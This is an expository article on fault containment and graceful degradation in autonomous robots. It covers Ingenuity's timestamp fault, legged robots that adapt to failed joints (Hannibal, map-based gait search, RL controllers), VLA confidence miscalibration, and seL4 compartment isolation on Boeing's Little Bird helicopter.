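# Graceful degradation and fault containment in autonomous robots with learned components

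## Faults, containment and reduced function, and how learned components fail

Graceful degradation is the ability of a machine to keep some useful, bounded function after part of it fails. Fault containment is design that stops an error in one part from corrupting the others. Both ideas come from dependable computing, the engineering of computers for aircraft, spacecraft, power stations and other systems where a wrong output can do serious harm. Both are harder to achieve in autonomous robots because a robot acts on the physical world and often cannot simply stop. Many robots also rely on learned components, such as obstacle detectors, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

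### One lost image on Mars

On 22 May 2021 the helicopter Ingenuity made its sixth flight on Mars. The plan was to climb to 10 metres, fly 150 metres south-west at 4 metres per second, take pictures along a short southward leg, and land after another 50 metres. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains how the helicopter tracked its motion. An inertial measurement unit sensed accelerations and rotations, software added these up to estimate position, velocity and attitude, and a controller responded to the estimate 500 times a second. Because such estimates drift, a downward-looking camera also took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software used the timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear, then corrected the estimate using the difference between their predicted and actual positions.

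About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the Ingenuity helicopter's image pipeline lost a single picture. The loss itself hardly mattered, but every later picture reached the navigation software with the wrong timestamp. If the timestamps were off by one frame, or a thirtieth of a second, the helicopter would have moved some 13 centimetres in that time, and the software would have repeatedly corrected for a displacement that did not exist. Ingenuity began to swing back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power consumption spiked, but it landed within about 5 metres of the intended spot.

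The standard vocabulary for such events grew out of a joint committee of computing specialists formed in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) refined it. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong service that others see. On Ingenuity, the fault was in the image pipeline, where it had apparently stayed dormant through five flights. The error was the wrong timestamps and, soon after, the wrong motion estimates, and the failure was the helicopter's swinging.

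The chain repeats at every boundary between components, because one component's failure is a fault for any component that uses its output. The pipeline gave bad timestamps to the navigation software, which gave bad estimates to the controller, which sent large, useless commands to a healthy rotor system. Containment means breaking this chain. Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, define it as keeping an error within a bounded area so that other components do not fail.

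For most of the flight, Ingenuity had no such boundary between the camera and the controls. Engineers had programmed the helicopter to ignore its camera during the final descent to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground, which happened to create a boundary there. Once the helicopter stopped using the images, it stopped swinging, levelled and touched down at its design speed. Until then, it relied on its stability margin. The designers had built the flight controller to stay stable despite large errors, including timing errors. A stability margin lets an error spread through the system, so the other components must be able to tolerate it.

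Ingenuity's behavior was partly graceful degradation. Avižienis and colleagues say a system is in a degraded mode when it still offers a subset of the services its users need, such as slow, limited or emergency service. Ingenuity kept flying, the service that mattered, but nobody had chosen the wobble as a reduced mode or set a limit to it in advance. NASA's software engineering handbook calls it highly desirable for a spacecraft's performance to degrade predictably, so that there is time to detect the failure. A robot that drops to half speed when a sensor fails meets that standard much better than one that carries on at full speed and lurches.

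After a fault, a fail-safe system goes to a harmless state, while a fail-operational system must keep working because no harmless state is at hand. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually be fail-safe because it can stop. A helicopter 10 metres up cannot, because cutting the motors would make it crash. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, gives less obvious cases, including a balancing robot, a platform carrying a person and a gripper holding something hot. Many robots need to stay operational only for a while. Ingenuity, for example, had to keep flying until it reached the ground, where it could safely do nothing.

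### Handling the fault before the hazard develops

Engineers usually divide fault handling into five steps.

1. Detection: something notices an error. A watchdog timer raises an alarm when a program stops reporting on schedule, a reasonableness check rejects impossible values, and a comparator looks for disagreement between two units that do the same job.
2. Isolation: the system works out which part is at fault. A disagreement between two speed sensors proves that one of them is wrong without showing which.
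3. Containment: the system stops using the bad output or blocks its path. Much of this has to exist before any fault occurs, for example as separate memory and processor time for each program.
4. Reconfiguration or fallback: the remaining parts take over, perhaps at lower speed or in a smaller workspace, or a simpler backup controller replaces the main one.
5. Recovery: the system returns to a state from which normal work can resume.

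The steps do not always follow the listed order. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against continuing a dangerous motion unchanged just because the diagnosis is uncertain, so a robot may have to slow down at step one and find the cause later. Recovery also differs from that in an office computer, where the most common method is rollback, which returns the machine to a saved earlier state. Lussier and colleagues note that rollback fits poorly with hard real-time deadlines. Restoring a robot's memory also does not undo physical events, such as dropping a cup.

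A system must detect a fault and react to it within a limited time. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls this limit the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes the definition as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event.

A warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 1 metre to stop. If its range sensor freezes when a pallet is 3 metres ahead, the robot can travel 2 more metres before it must brake to avoid a collision, so the brakes must engage within one second of the fault. A monitor that waits for three suspicious readings in a row takes 0.6 seconds at five readings a second. At two readings a second it takes 1.5 seconds, and raises its alarm as the robot hits the pallet. Waiting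 for three readings is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but the robot travels farther before it brakes. The time limit is also less exact than this calculation suggests. According to the same paper, engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but current practice relies on subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins.

After a serious fault, many spacecraft enter safe mode, a step called safing, and wait for people on Earth to investigate. NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023) describes safe mode as a reduced subset of the main software, with tasks such as restoring power and communication and conserving fuel. This fail-safe design works well for a craft that can coast, but it halts the mission, sometimes for a fault that the craft could have worked around.

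*Simulating Fault Protection and GNC Interactions for System-Level Behavior Assessments* (Fesq, Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that unnecessary safing reduces mission performance, and that engineers traditionally design fault protection to survive only one fault even though the spare parts on board would often allow more. The project, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) with partners at MIT and the company Okean Solutions, simulated a spacecraft's attitude control system, which keeps the spacecraft pointing the right way. The simulated system had redundant sensors and actuators, and the team injected faults into it.

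A program called MONSID diagnosed the faults. It holds software models of the hardware and checks whether the readings are consistent with them. When they are not, it uses constraint suspension, which in essence means setting aside the model of one component at a time to find the one whose removal makes everything else consistent again. A second program, the mode commander, then checks whether enough healthy components remain to control the craft. If so, it keeps the craft under control in a reduced mode. For example, a spacecraft with four reaction wheels, the spinning flywheels that turn it, can typically still turn about every axis with three.

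Fesq and colleagues report that, in simulation, this gave a baseline form of graceful degradation under several simultaneous faults. The result depends on step two of the list. Safing requires only detecting a fault, whereas continued operation requires identifying it, and a mistaken diagnosis could leave the craft steering with the broken part. The method also assumes that engineers can write down how each healthy component behaves, which they can do for a wheel or a gyroscope but mostly not for a neural network.

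### How written code fails, and how trained models fail

The failures people usually expect from software are helpful to designers of protection because simple devices can detect them without modelling the program's task. A watchdog timer detects a crash or a missed deadline, and a range check detects a number outside its permitted range.

A trained model rarely shows such signs when it fails. OpenVLA, for example, is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns motor commands. At each step it produces seven values, one for each dimension of the robot's movement, and it chooses each value from a fixed set of bins, so the output always has the right form and stays within the range of the bins. If the gripper closes without grasping the object, the network still returns seven valid numbers on schedule. The numbers are wrong,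 but neither the watchdog nor the range check detects the error.

A model's own confidence may not fall when things go wrong. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, tested this in simulation with OpenVLA, which completed 58 of 100 held-out task set-ups. Godwin measured confidence as the probability that the network assigned to its chosen action in the least certain of the seven dimensions, then tested how well low confidence predicted failure. The unmodified model had an AUROC of 0.4485, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen success. With 100 attempts, that is indistinguishable from guessing, which would score 0.5.

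The reason is that the model was trained to imitate demonstrated movements, which did not teach it whether a movement would succeed. When Godwin retrained it on successful and failed attempts, the same measure rose to about 0.73, so a model can at least partly learn to predict success. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, had already found such models miscalibrated, meaning that their stated confidence does not match how often they succeed. Godwin's experiment covers one model and one simulated benchmark, so it is little guide to how other robots would score, but it is enough to show that a network's confidence can't be trusted without testing.

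Some failures of learned components are easier to detect than others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides the failures of learned policies, the models that choose a robot's actions, into two kinds. In erratic failures, the model's planned actions change abruptly from one moment to the next, which a statistical test can detect. In failures of task progression, the robot consistently takes actions that do not solve the task. Its movements still look smooth and purposeful, so a monitor needs information about the task to detect the failure.

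The wrong action then changes what the robot sees next. If a fumbled grasp knocks the bowl over, the next image shows a scene unlike the demonstrations, which is called an out-of-distribution input. Partitions inside the computer can't block this error because it passes from the gripper to the camera through the physical scene. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, measured the effect with 2,178 simulated scenes taken from robot models' own failures. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the same model, completed between 94% and 98% of the ordinary tasks in the four groups of the original benchmark, but between 16% and 33% when it started from the failure scenes. Where a failure had left another object blocking the task, all six models tested scored zero on the most varied group of tasks. The comparison is harsh because every scene comes from a run that had already gone wrong,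 but these are the scenes a robot must handle to degrade gracefully.

Learned components are hard to check because they lack a specification. Testers of ordinary software compare its behaviour with a written description of what it should do. Once Ingenuity's engineers knew of the timestamp problem, they could state precisely what had gone wrong, because the correct timestamp of a picture is the time when the camera took it. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what counts as a pedestrian; if somebody could, there would be little need to train a detector. A runtime monitor, the software or hardware that watches a component during operation and checks whether its output can be trusted, therefore needs another reference, such as a second sensor, the laws of motion, or a record of what the training data looked like. Each of these covers only part of what the model does.

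Hand-written code, like learned code, can fail without an obvious sign of error. Ingenuity's navigation code was hand-written, and its timestamps were well-formed but wrong. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* sorts 55 serious software incidents from 1962 to 2023, nearly all in aerospace. The software produced wrong output in 85% of them and stopped producing output in only 15%. Mars Climate Orbiter, for example, was lost in 1999 because a confusion of metric and imperial units gave it plausible but wrong numbers. In 40% of the incidents the underlying problem was missing code, often for a situation nobody had anticipated, which closely resembles a gap in a training set.

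These percentages probably exaggerate how often written code fails silently, because Prokop counted only incidents that ended in death, injury, loss, delay or a close call. A crash that a watchdog caught in time would not have been included. Still, the percentages show that written components can also be silently wrong, so they differ from learned ones in degree. Engineers more often have a reference to check a written component against, and when they find a fault they can usually identify the line or missing case responsible. Correcting a network means retraining it, which may change its behaviour elsewhere. Godwin's retrained versions were better at signalling failure but completed an average of 55 of the 100 tasks instead of 58.

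### Why three copies of a network are no safer than one

The classical protection against a bad component is to install three and take a majority vote. Suppose each unit gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 cases, and the units fail independently. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of them are wrong together. With *p* = 0.001, the probability of that is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. Three mediocre units have become one that is more than 300 times better.

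Voting among redundant computers reduces failures only if the computers fail independently. If three computers run the same trained network on the same image, all three return the same answer. When the network is wrong in one case in 1,000, all three are wrong in that same case, the vote is unanimous, and the system still fails once in 1,000. The extra copies protect against a burnt-out processor but not against a mistake the network has learned, because the comparator has no disagreement to detect.

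Voting among three units protects much less when their failures are only partly independent. If one failure in ten is a common-cause failure, meaning that its cause affects all three units at once, these shared failures alone occur once in 10,000 cases. That is over 30 times the rate if all failures were independent, and better voting cannot remove them.

Redundant units that run the same software can fail together, as aerospace accidents and incidents involving conventionally written software have shown. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software. The active unit detected a numeric overflow and shut down as designed, but the backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. Shutting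 down was a fail-safe response, but the rocket needed to be fail-operational. In 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei, disabling the spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped the aircraft about 9 metres before the end of the runway. The software had by then been used for more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another such event.

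Writing several versions of the software helps somewhat, but the versions can share faults. Ashmore and colleagues describe an experiment in which 27 students each wrote a program to the same requirements; the programs shared more faults than independent work would have produced. Separate versions also cannot protect against a mistake in the requirements themselves. For neural networks, the training data plays much the same role as the requirements, so two networks of different design trained on the same images would probably share many blind spots. Separate sensors make the inputs somewhat more independent, but fog can obscure the view of two cameras on the same robot.

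Four questions apply to any robot that has lost a part: what detected the fault, what contained it, what function remained, and what the protection assumed. NASA's account of Ingenuity's sixth flight mentions no onboard detector. A rule written for smooth landings contained the error by using only the inertial sensor for the last few metres, and the helicopter could still fly and land. The protection assumed that this sensor alone was good enough over that distance, as it was that day. The camera navigation also relied on the assumption that the Martian ground would have features to track. Ingenuity's rotor blades were severely damaged on its 72nd and last flight, and NASA's investigators think the most likely cause was a lack of texture on the surface below.

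## Walking robots that carry on after a leg or sensor fails

Ingenuity survived its sixth flight because of its stability margin, without its software diagnosing the fault. Engineers have tried more deliberate methods on walking robots, because a robot with four or six legs can often walk on fewer if it changes its gait. They have produced that change in three ways: by writing a rule for each fault, by letting the damaged robot search for a new gait, and by training a controller in simulation on robots whose joints fail.

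### Hannibal and its written rules

Rodney Brooks's group at MIT built Hannibal, a six-legged robot the size of a bread box, to study how small rovers might explore planets where nobody can repair them. It weighed about 6 pounds and had 19 motors, more than 100 sensors and eight small computers. In *Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot* (1994), Cynthia Ferrell described how the robot handled broken parts. Ferrell, who now publishes as Cynthia Breazeal, included more of the measurements in a longer report, *Robust Agent Control of an Autonomous Robot with Many Sensors and Actuators*.

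The controller's low-level programs turned raw readings into simple facts about each leg, such as whether the foot was on the ground, and its high-level programs used those facts to choose the robot's behaviour. Ferrell calls the programs that produce these facts virtual sensors. The controller was meant to stop bad readings at the virtual sensors, because an error about one foot could trigger the wrong behaviour in the whole robot.

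Detecting failures was the hard part, because Hannibal had no map of the terrain and could not predict what a foot sensor should read on the next step. But its leg movements were programmed. In each phase of a step, a leg went through a start, a middle and an end, with an extra state for events such as stepping into a hole. One program per sensor translated the readings into these states and checked that the states came in the right order and on time. A sensor stuck at one value would fail this check.

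A faulty sensor can still give a believable sequence of readings, for example by indicating firm ground where there is a hole. Another program therefore compared the sensors on the same leg ten times a second. It counted each reading as a vote for every leg state it fitted, ruled out states the leg could not have reached yet, and chose the remaining state with the most votes.

Both checks changed a single number for each sensor, which Ferrell calls its pain level. Each disagreement raised the number and each agreement lowered it, and the software marked the sensor as broken when the number rose above a threshold. Later agreements cancelled out a stray reading, so only a persistent fault crossed the threshold. As with the warehouse robot's three suspicious readings, a lower threshold lets the robot react faster but marks more healthy sensors as broken.

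Once the software had marked a sensor as broken, it left that sensor out of both the vote and the virtual sensor. To detect ground contact, Hannibal normally combined a shoulder angle sensor, a gauge of the load on the leg and a sensor in the ankle. Ferrell ran 200 trials with each combination of working sensors tested, and the robot detected the ground every time, but it was slower with fewer sensors. With all three, it had to wait an extra interval before the next step in 3 of the 200 trials. With only the load gauge or only the ankle sensor missing, it waited in 8 or 9. With the shoulder sensor alone, it waited in 120, because the leg had to come to a complete stop before the software could tell that it had landed.

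Masking cannot help when a hip or shoulder motor fails, because the leg can no longer hold up the body. Ferrell wrote no separate detector for motor failures. When the shoulder motor failed, the leg no longer moved as programmed, and the shoulder, load and ankle sensors all appeared broken at once. The software treated a bad hip or shoulder angle sensor as a lost leg, whichever part had failed. This diagnosis was often wrong, but it did no harm because every such fault required the same response.

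In that response, the software braked the leg's motors and switched to a slow wave gait, in which steps run from the back leg to the front along each side. A six-legged robot using this gait stays stable after losing any one leg or both middle legs. The software also fixed the failed leg's ground-contact signal at "true", because the working legs would otherwise have waited for that leg to land before taking another step.

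Hannibal could also return parts to use. If a sensor's readings made sense again, its pain level fell below the threshold and the software started using it again. A disabled leg provides no such evidence, so the robot retried it periodically and disabled it again if it still failed.

Ferrell tested the system on flat ground with holes and cliffs by disconnecting sensor and motor wires and by shifting reference voltages to imitate drift. The sensors failed individually, together and one after another in various orders. A shoulder shaft also sheared off accidentally during the tests, adding a mechanical fault. Detection, recovery and readmission each took no more than two step cycles. All the deliberate faults were on the left front leg, although the other five legs ran the same programs.

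The robot walked much more slowly with a leg disabled than in the same gait on six good legs, and it had little stability to spare. By Ferrell's geometric analysis, its stability would be borderline with a leg missing altogether, but the disabled leg was braked with its foot on the ground, which kept the robot steady. Ferrell counted that losing two legs outside the middle pair could end stable walking, while the robot could still walk with 54 faults if they were in the right places. The fault handling took about as much code as all of Hannibal's flat and rough-terrain walking combined. It also relied on sensor models tuned to particular ground, and Ferrell warned that a healthy sensor might look broken in mud.

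### Searching for a gait that still works

Ferrell considered giving Hannibal a stock of gaits to try in turn, but rejected the idea because the robot would have to try unstable gaits until it found a good one, and would react only after its walking had deteriorated. Twenty years later, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) made the idea practical in *Robots that can adapt like animals* by computing in advance which gaits were worth trying. They argue against relying on diagnosis because it fails whenever the robot misidentifies the fault or has no plan for it.

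Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers defined each gait by setting the size and timing of each joint's swing. That was far too many to search on a damaged robot, so the researchers described each gait with six numbers, the fraction of time that each leg touches the ground. With five possible values per leg, from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, this gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait.

An algorithm called MAP-Elites then filled in the map using a simulation of the intact robot. It generated random gaits, measured their speed and kept the fastest of each type. It then repeatedly picked a stored gait, altered it at random, simulated the result and kept the new gait if it was faster than the stored one of the same type. Forty million repetitions took about two weeks on one computer and produced a map of some 13,000 gaits. The map included fast gaits that hardly used the left middle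 leg, although nobody had simulated the loss of that leg.

When the real robot's performance drops, it tries the gait with the best predicted speed and measures the result with a depth camera. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait an expected speed and an uncertainty. After one trial, and ignoring measurement noise, the correction comes down to

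new prediction = map's prediction + *k* × (measured speed − predicted speed of the gait tried),

where *k* is 1 for the gait just tried and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the legs very differently. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second and the damaged robot manages 0.10. A similar gait with *k* = 0.8 and a map value of 0.28 drops to 0.12. A very different one with *k* = 0.1 and a map value of 0.26 drops only to 0.24, so the robot tries that next. A single poor trial can rule out a whole family of gaits that lean on the broken leg.

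The selection rule also favours gaits whose speed is uncertain, so that the robot does not settle too early on one region of the map. The search ends when a measured speed exceeds 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed of the gaits it found with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

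| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found by the search (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With two legs missing, the robot still reached about half the speed of its best undamaged gait. But the standard gait is a weak baseline because it does not adjust for damage. A robot with Hannibal's rules would have switched to a gait suited to five legs, and the experiment does not compare the search with those rules.

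Across the four kinds of serious leg damage, the median search took 66 seconds and eight trials, and nine runs in ten took between 24 and 134 seconds. The team also tested an eight-joint robot arm under 14 kinds of damage, including a joint stuck at 45 degrees. The arm usually recovered its aim within 30 seconds. When the researchers searched the 36 numbers without the map, they found no working gait.

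A minute of experiments is acceptable on a laboratory floor but could destroy a robot beside a cliff, where one bad step may be enough. The method also relies on the depth camera to measure speed, and a wrong measurement would steer the search towards the wrong gaits. Finally, the robot needs redundant parts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019), which describes a later variant, observes that gaits suited to an intact robot carry over to a damaged one mainly in complex machines such as humanoids and many-legged robots.

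### Training with simulated joint failures

With reinforcement learning, most of the adaptation happens before the robot is damaged. A neural network controls a simulated robot, and training adjusts the network to raise a score for how well the robot walks. If joints fail at random during training, the network has to learn to control damaged robots as well as intact ones. The trained controller needs no search after a fault, because the same network that produces normal walking also compensates for the fault.

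Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a controller for Kyon, a 68-kilogram four-legged robot with 12 joints. In each simulated run, a randomly chosen joint lost power at a random moment. At first the failing motor kept a quarter of its torque. Whenever the robot followed its commands well enough despite the fault, the researchers reduced that torque slightly for the next run, until the motor produced none. They trained with 8,192 simulated robots at once, on pyramids with steps up to 12 centimetres high.

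The network that controls walking receives no signal that a joint has failed. During training, a second network scores the walking using the full state of the simulation, including which joint is broken. It condenses this state into 32 numbers, which the walking network learns to reproduce from its recent sensor readings. Only the walking network runs on the robot.

Gravina and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from adding one earlier set of readings, taken a fiftieth of a second before the current set. This is probably because a healthy joint can be far from its target while still moving toward it, and two readings show whether it is moving as commanded.

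The researchers excluded a broken leg from the reward for regular footfalls, so the network could learn other uses for it. After a hip fault, the leg often still helped with balance. Knee faults were generally the hardest, and the simulated robot often switched to walking on three legs. The network also made the robot step faster while only one foot was on the ground and slower while two were. This adjustment matters more for a heavy robot, which cannot recover with a burst of rapid steps.

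The team cut power to the real Kyon's rear left knee while the robot was walking on flat ground, and it kept walking. The paper does not give the number of trials or falls, so the run shows that the method can work on hardware but not how reliable it is.

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, with an arm mounted on its back. The arm makes a leg fault more dangerous because the robot tilts its body to extend the arm's reach, which may put weight on the broken leg.

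The controller also has a fault estimator and a posture module. The estimator uses a short history of leg readings to estimate the probability that each of the 12 leg joints is faulty. The posture module then changes the requested tilt to reduce the load on the faulty leg. In one test, with the front left knee motor at a quarter of its torque, that leg's share of the load fell from about 30% to 20%.

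The team trained the controller only on weakened motors, some with no torque left, and added a locked joint in the hardware tests. The robot had to pick up an object from the floor and place it on a table, with 20 trials for each combination of fault and table height.

| Table height | Weakened motor: upright / task done | Motor with no torque: upright / task done | Locked joint: upright / task done |
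|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 20 / 19 | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 |
| 75 cm | 20 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 17 / 14 |
| 90 cm | 19 / 16 | 16 / 13 | 14 / 9 |

At the highest table with a locked joint, the robot stayed upright in 14 of 20 trials but finished the task in only nine. Zhong and colleagues explain that the posture module did not allow the extreme tilt needed to reach so high. This is graceful degradation in the strict sense, since the robot gives up reach to stay standing. However, 20 trials is a small sample, so the true rate of staying upright could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

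The drop from one column to the next is also hard to interpret. In the paper's demonstrations, the weakened motor was in a hip, the motor with no torque was in a thigh joint, and the locked joint was a knee. If the counted trials followed the same pattern, some of the decline comes from which joint was affected rather than from the type of fault.

The difference between the two controllers was clearer in simulation. Across six joints tested with no motor torque, the full controller stayed upright in 80.8% of runs, compared with 29.4% for an existing controller that had no protection against faults. The full controller stayed upright in nearly 90% of runs for the hip joint with the best result, but in only 67.2% for the front left knee. With a joint's motor at a tenth of its torque, the full controller also kept close to the commanded 0.4 metres per second, while the existing one could not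 make steady progress for several of the joints.

Other designs use an explicit list of conditions. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) covers four on the Go2: no fault, a failed left front leg, a failed left hind leg, and two failed hind legs, which force the robot to drag its body.

Humanoid makers have published less about failed joints. In *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Figure stated that it trained its walking controller on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties, and exposed them to trips, shoves and changes in how the motors respond. This is the company's own account of its training, and a motor that responds differently is a much milder problem than one that has stopped. A humanoid with a failed knee also has only one working leg.

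### What each approach does about a locked knee

A locked knee is a useful fault for comparing the three approaches, because the leg can still carry weight but no longer bends. Ferrell did not test a jammed joint on Hannibal. Her closest rule covers a leg that does not move as programmed. It would probably detect a jammed hip or shoulder within a couple of steps, since the angle reading would stop changing. The robot would then stop using the whole leg, including any motors that still worked. But the rule depends on the braked leg's foot resting on the ground. If a joint jammed with the foot in the air, Hannibal would be on the borderline of stability that Ferrell had calculated.

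The method of Cully and colleagues needs no rule for a locked knee. The robot would detect only that it had slowed down, then try perhaps eight gaits over about a minute. It might find one that uses the stiff leg as a peg, which Hannibal's rule could never do. Successful tests on an arm with a stuck joint make this plausible, but the walking tests did not include a locked joint.

Zhong and colleagues' trained controller has direct evidence of the fault and starts to compensate in a fraction of a second. But nobody could have predicted from its design, without running trials, that it would survive a locked knee in 19 of 20 trials at one table height and 14 of 20 at another. Testing all 12 leg joints with three types of fault at three table heights, 20 trials each, would take 2,160 trials, and the team ran 180. Hannibal's rules also missed cases, but an engineer could list the faults that had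 a rule and look for those that did not.

### When compensation hides the damage

A robot that compensates well for a fault may give its operators no reason to inspect it. Suppose a trained controller adapts to a dead hip motor so smoothly that the robot still finishes its rounds on time. Nobody repairs the motor, and the robot keeps working with less ability to tolerate another fault. When a second joint fails weeks later, the robot falls, and the failure looks sudden to the operators because they never noticed the first fault.

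Hannibal's ground-contact tests show that a robot's outward performance can give little warning that its sensors are failing. Losing one of the three sensors raised the number of delayed steps from 3 in 200 to 8 or 9, an increase an observer would hardly notice. Losing a second raised it to 120. The robot still detected the ground every time, but it had only one sensor left and nothing to check it against.

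Compensating for a fault can also wear out the healthy parts. Zhong and colleagues point out that holding a tilted posture puts sustained load on particular leg joints and raises the risk of overheating. A robot that shifts its weight off a bad leg loads the others more heavily, so an undetected fault may cause another to happen sooner.

Some walking controllers of the early 1990s could keep a robot upright after it lost a leg because their slowest gait happened to be stable on five. In 1993, Ferrell called this robustness, and reserved the term fault tolerance for systems that detect a failure and compensate for it specifically. Ferrell's robot Hannibal hid a sensor's failure from its high-level programs but kept a record of it, which an operator could in principle have read.

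The same separation is possible with a trained controller. Kyon's network represents the broken joint in some form in its 32 numbers, but those numbers have no labels that a mechanic could use. The estimator of Zhong and colleagues outputs a named joint and a probability. In a test that moved the fault to a different joint every second, it identified the right one in about 0.05 seconds. A robot could send that result to its operators while it kept walking, so a learned controller can compensate for damage without hiding it from them.

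The estimator would need more work before it could be used to report damage to operators. Its training labels only mark joints as faulty or healthy, so a high probability doesn't indicate how much torque remains. The labeled faults were all single weakened motors, so its accuracy on locked joints or two simultaneous faults needs separate testing. The walking controller also uses the estimate. In simulation, removing the estimator cut survival with a dead motor from 80.8% to 52.5%, so a missed fault could make the robot less stable as well as leave its operators uninformed.

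A simple check outside the network would reduce that dependence. Software can compare each joint's commanded and measured movement over several steps, much as Hannibal's monitors did, and record any joint that repeatedly moves less than commanded. The check would need a threshold that allows for rough ground and heavy loads, and it would miss some faults that a trained estimator detects. But it would not depend on the estimator's training data, and it could trigger a written rule, such as a lower speed limit and a return to base after the first dead joint, even if the robot still seemed to walk well.

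## The Little Bird helicopter: keeping software faults in separate compartments

A check that runs on the same computer as the software it checks can fail along with it. A neural network's program might overwrite the check's data in memory, or never finish a calculation and leave the check no time to run. Engineers guard against this by dividing the computer into compartments, so that software in one cannot disturb software in another. Boeing and several research teams tried the idea on a full-sized helicopter, and professional security testers then tried to break out of one of the compartments. An attack is a harder test than an accidental fault because an attacker looks for the place where damage matters most.

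### From one large program to separate compartments

The Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, though it carries a safety pilot during tests. It was one of two aircraft in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the programme's "Red Team" of testers broke into the original version in 2013 and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) adds that this took less than an hour.

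The helicopter has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, while the mission computer communicates with the ground station, manages the camera and sends commands to the flight computer. The original mission software was a single large program running on Linux, so a failure in any part of it could affect everything else.

The teams rebuilt the mission computer on seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core part of an operating system that controls access to memory, the processor and devices, and a microkernel contains as little else as possible. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for its developers to produce a machine-checked proof that the code behaves as its specification requires.

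Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion, in stages. They first moved the whole program into a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This added no protection, but it let them split the program across several virtual machines and then rewrite the most critical parts as small programs that run directly on the kernel. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux in its own virtual machine and assumed it had flaws.

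The flight computer kept a commercial operating system with no such proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The camera therefore shared a computer with the critical software that passed commands to the flight computer, but not with the control loops that kept the helicopter in the air.

DARPA's *HACMS* describes the tests that followed. The Red Team had six weeks to break into the converted helicopter and failed. DARPA then gave the team control of the camera compartment, in effect assuming it had already failed, but the team could not get from there into any other compartment. The isolation also held in flight in February 2017, when the helicopter completed an autonomous mission with the camera compartment compromised and the safety pilot never touched the controls. The Red Team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues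 quote, found no breach of isolation in the verified components.

Six weeks of failed attempts by one team would be modest evidence on its own. The proof covers every possible sequence of actions by the software in a compartment, including those nobody tried, but it assumes that the hardware works correctly and that engineers configured the system as intended.

### What each barrier stops

Separate memory is the oldest barrier. Each compartment has a table of the memory it may use, and if a program tries to access an address outside the table, the processor interrupts it and transfers control to the kernel. In seL4, a program can reach memory or any other resource only through a capability, a record held by the kernel that identifies the resource and the kinds of access allowed. The proofs show that no program can change data unless the system's access policy allows it. A bug in an image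 decoder can therefore corrupt the decoder's own data but not a waypoint in the mission manager. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so the system also needs hardware that restricts where each device may write.

Memory protection does not stop a program stuck in an endless loop from using up processor time that other programs need. Giving critical programs a higher priority does not fully solve this. Heiser (2026), one of seL4's developers, points out that a less critical task may have the tighter deadline and must then be able to interrupt a critical one. A network driver, for example, may need to respond within a millisecond. If it has high priority and gets stuck, the critical task never runs.

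In *Scheduling context capabilities*, Lyons, McLeod and colleagues therefore made processor time a resource that the kernel hands out, like memory. Each thread, or running sequence of instructions, has a budget of processor time that it can use in each period. If the stuck driver has a budget of 2 milliseconds in every 10, at least 8 are left for everything else.

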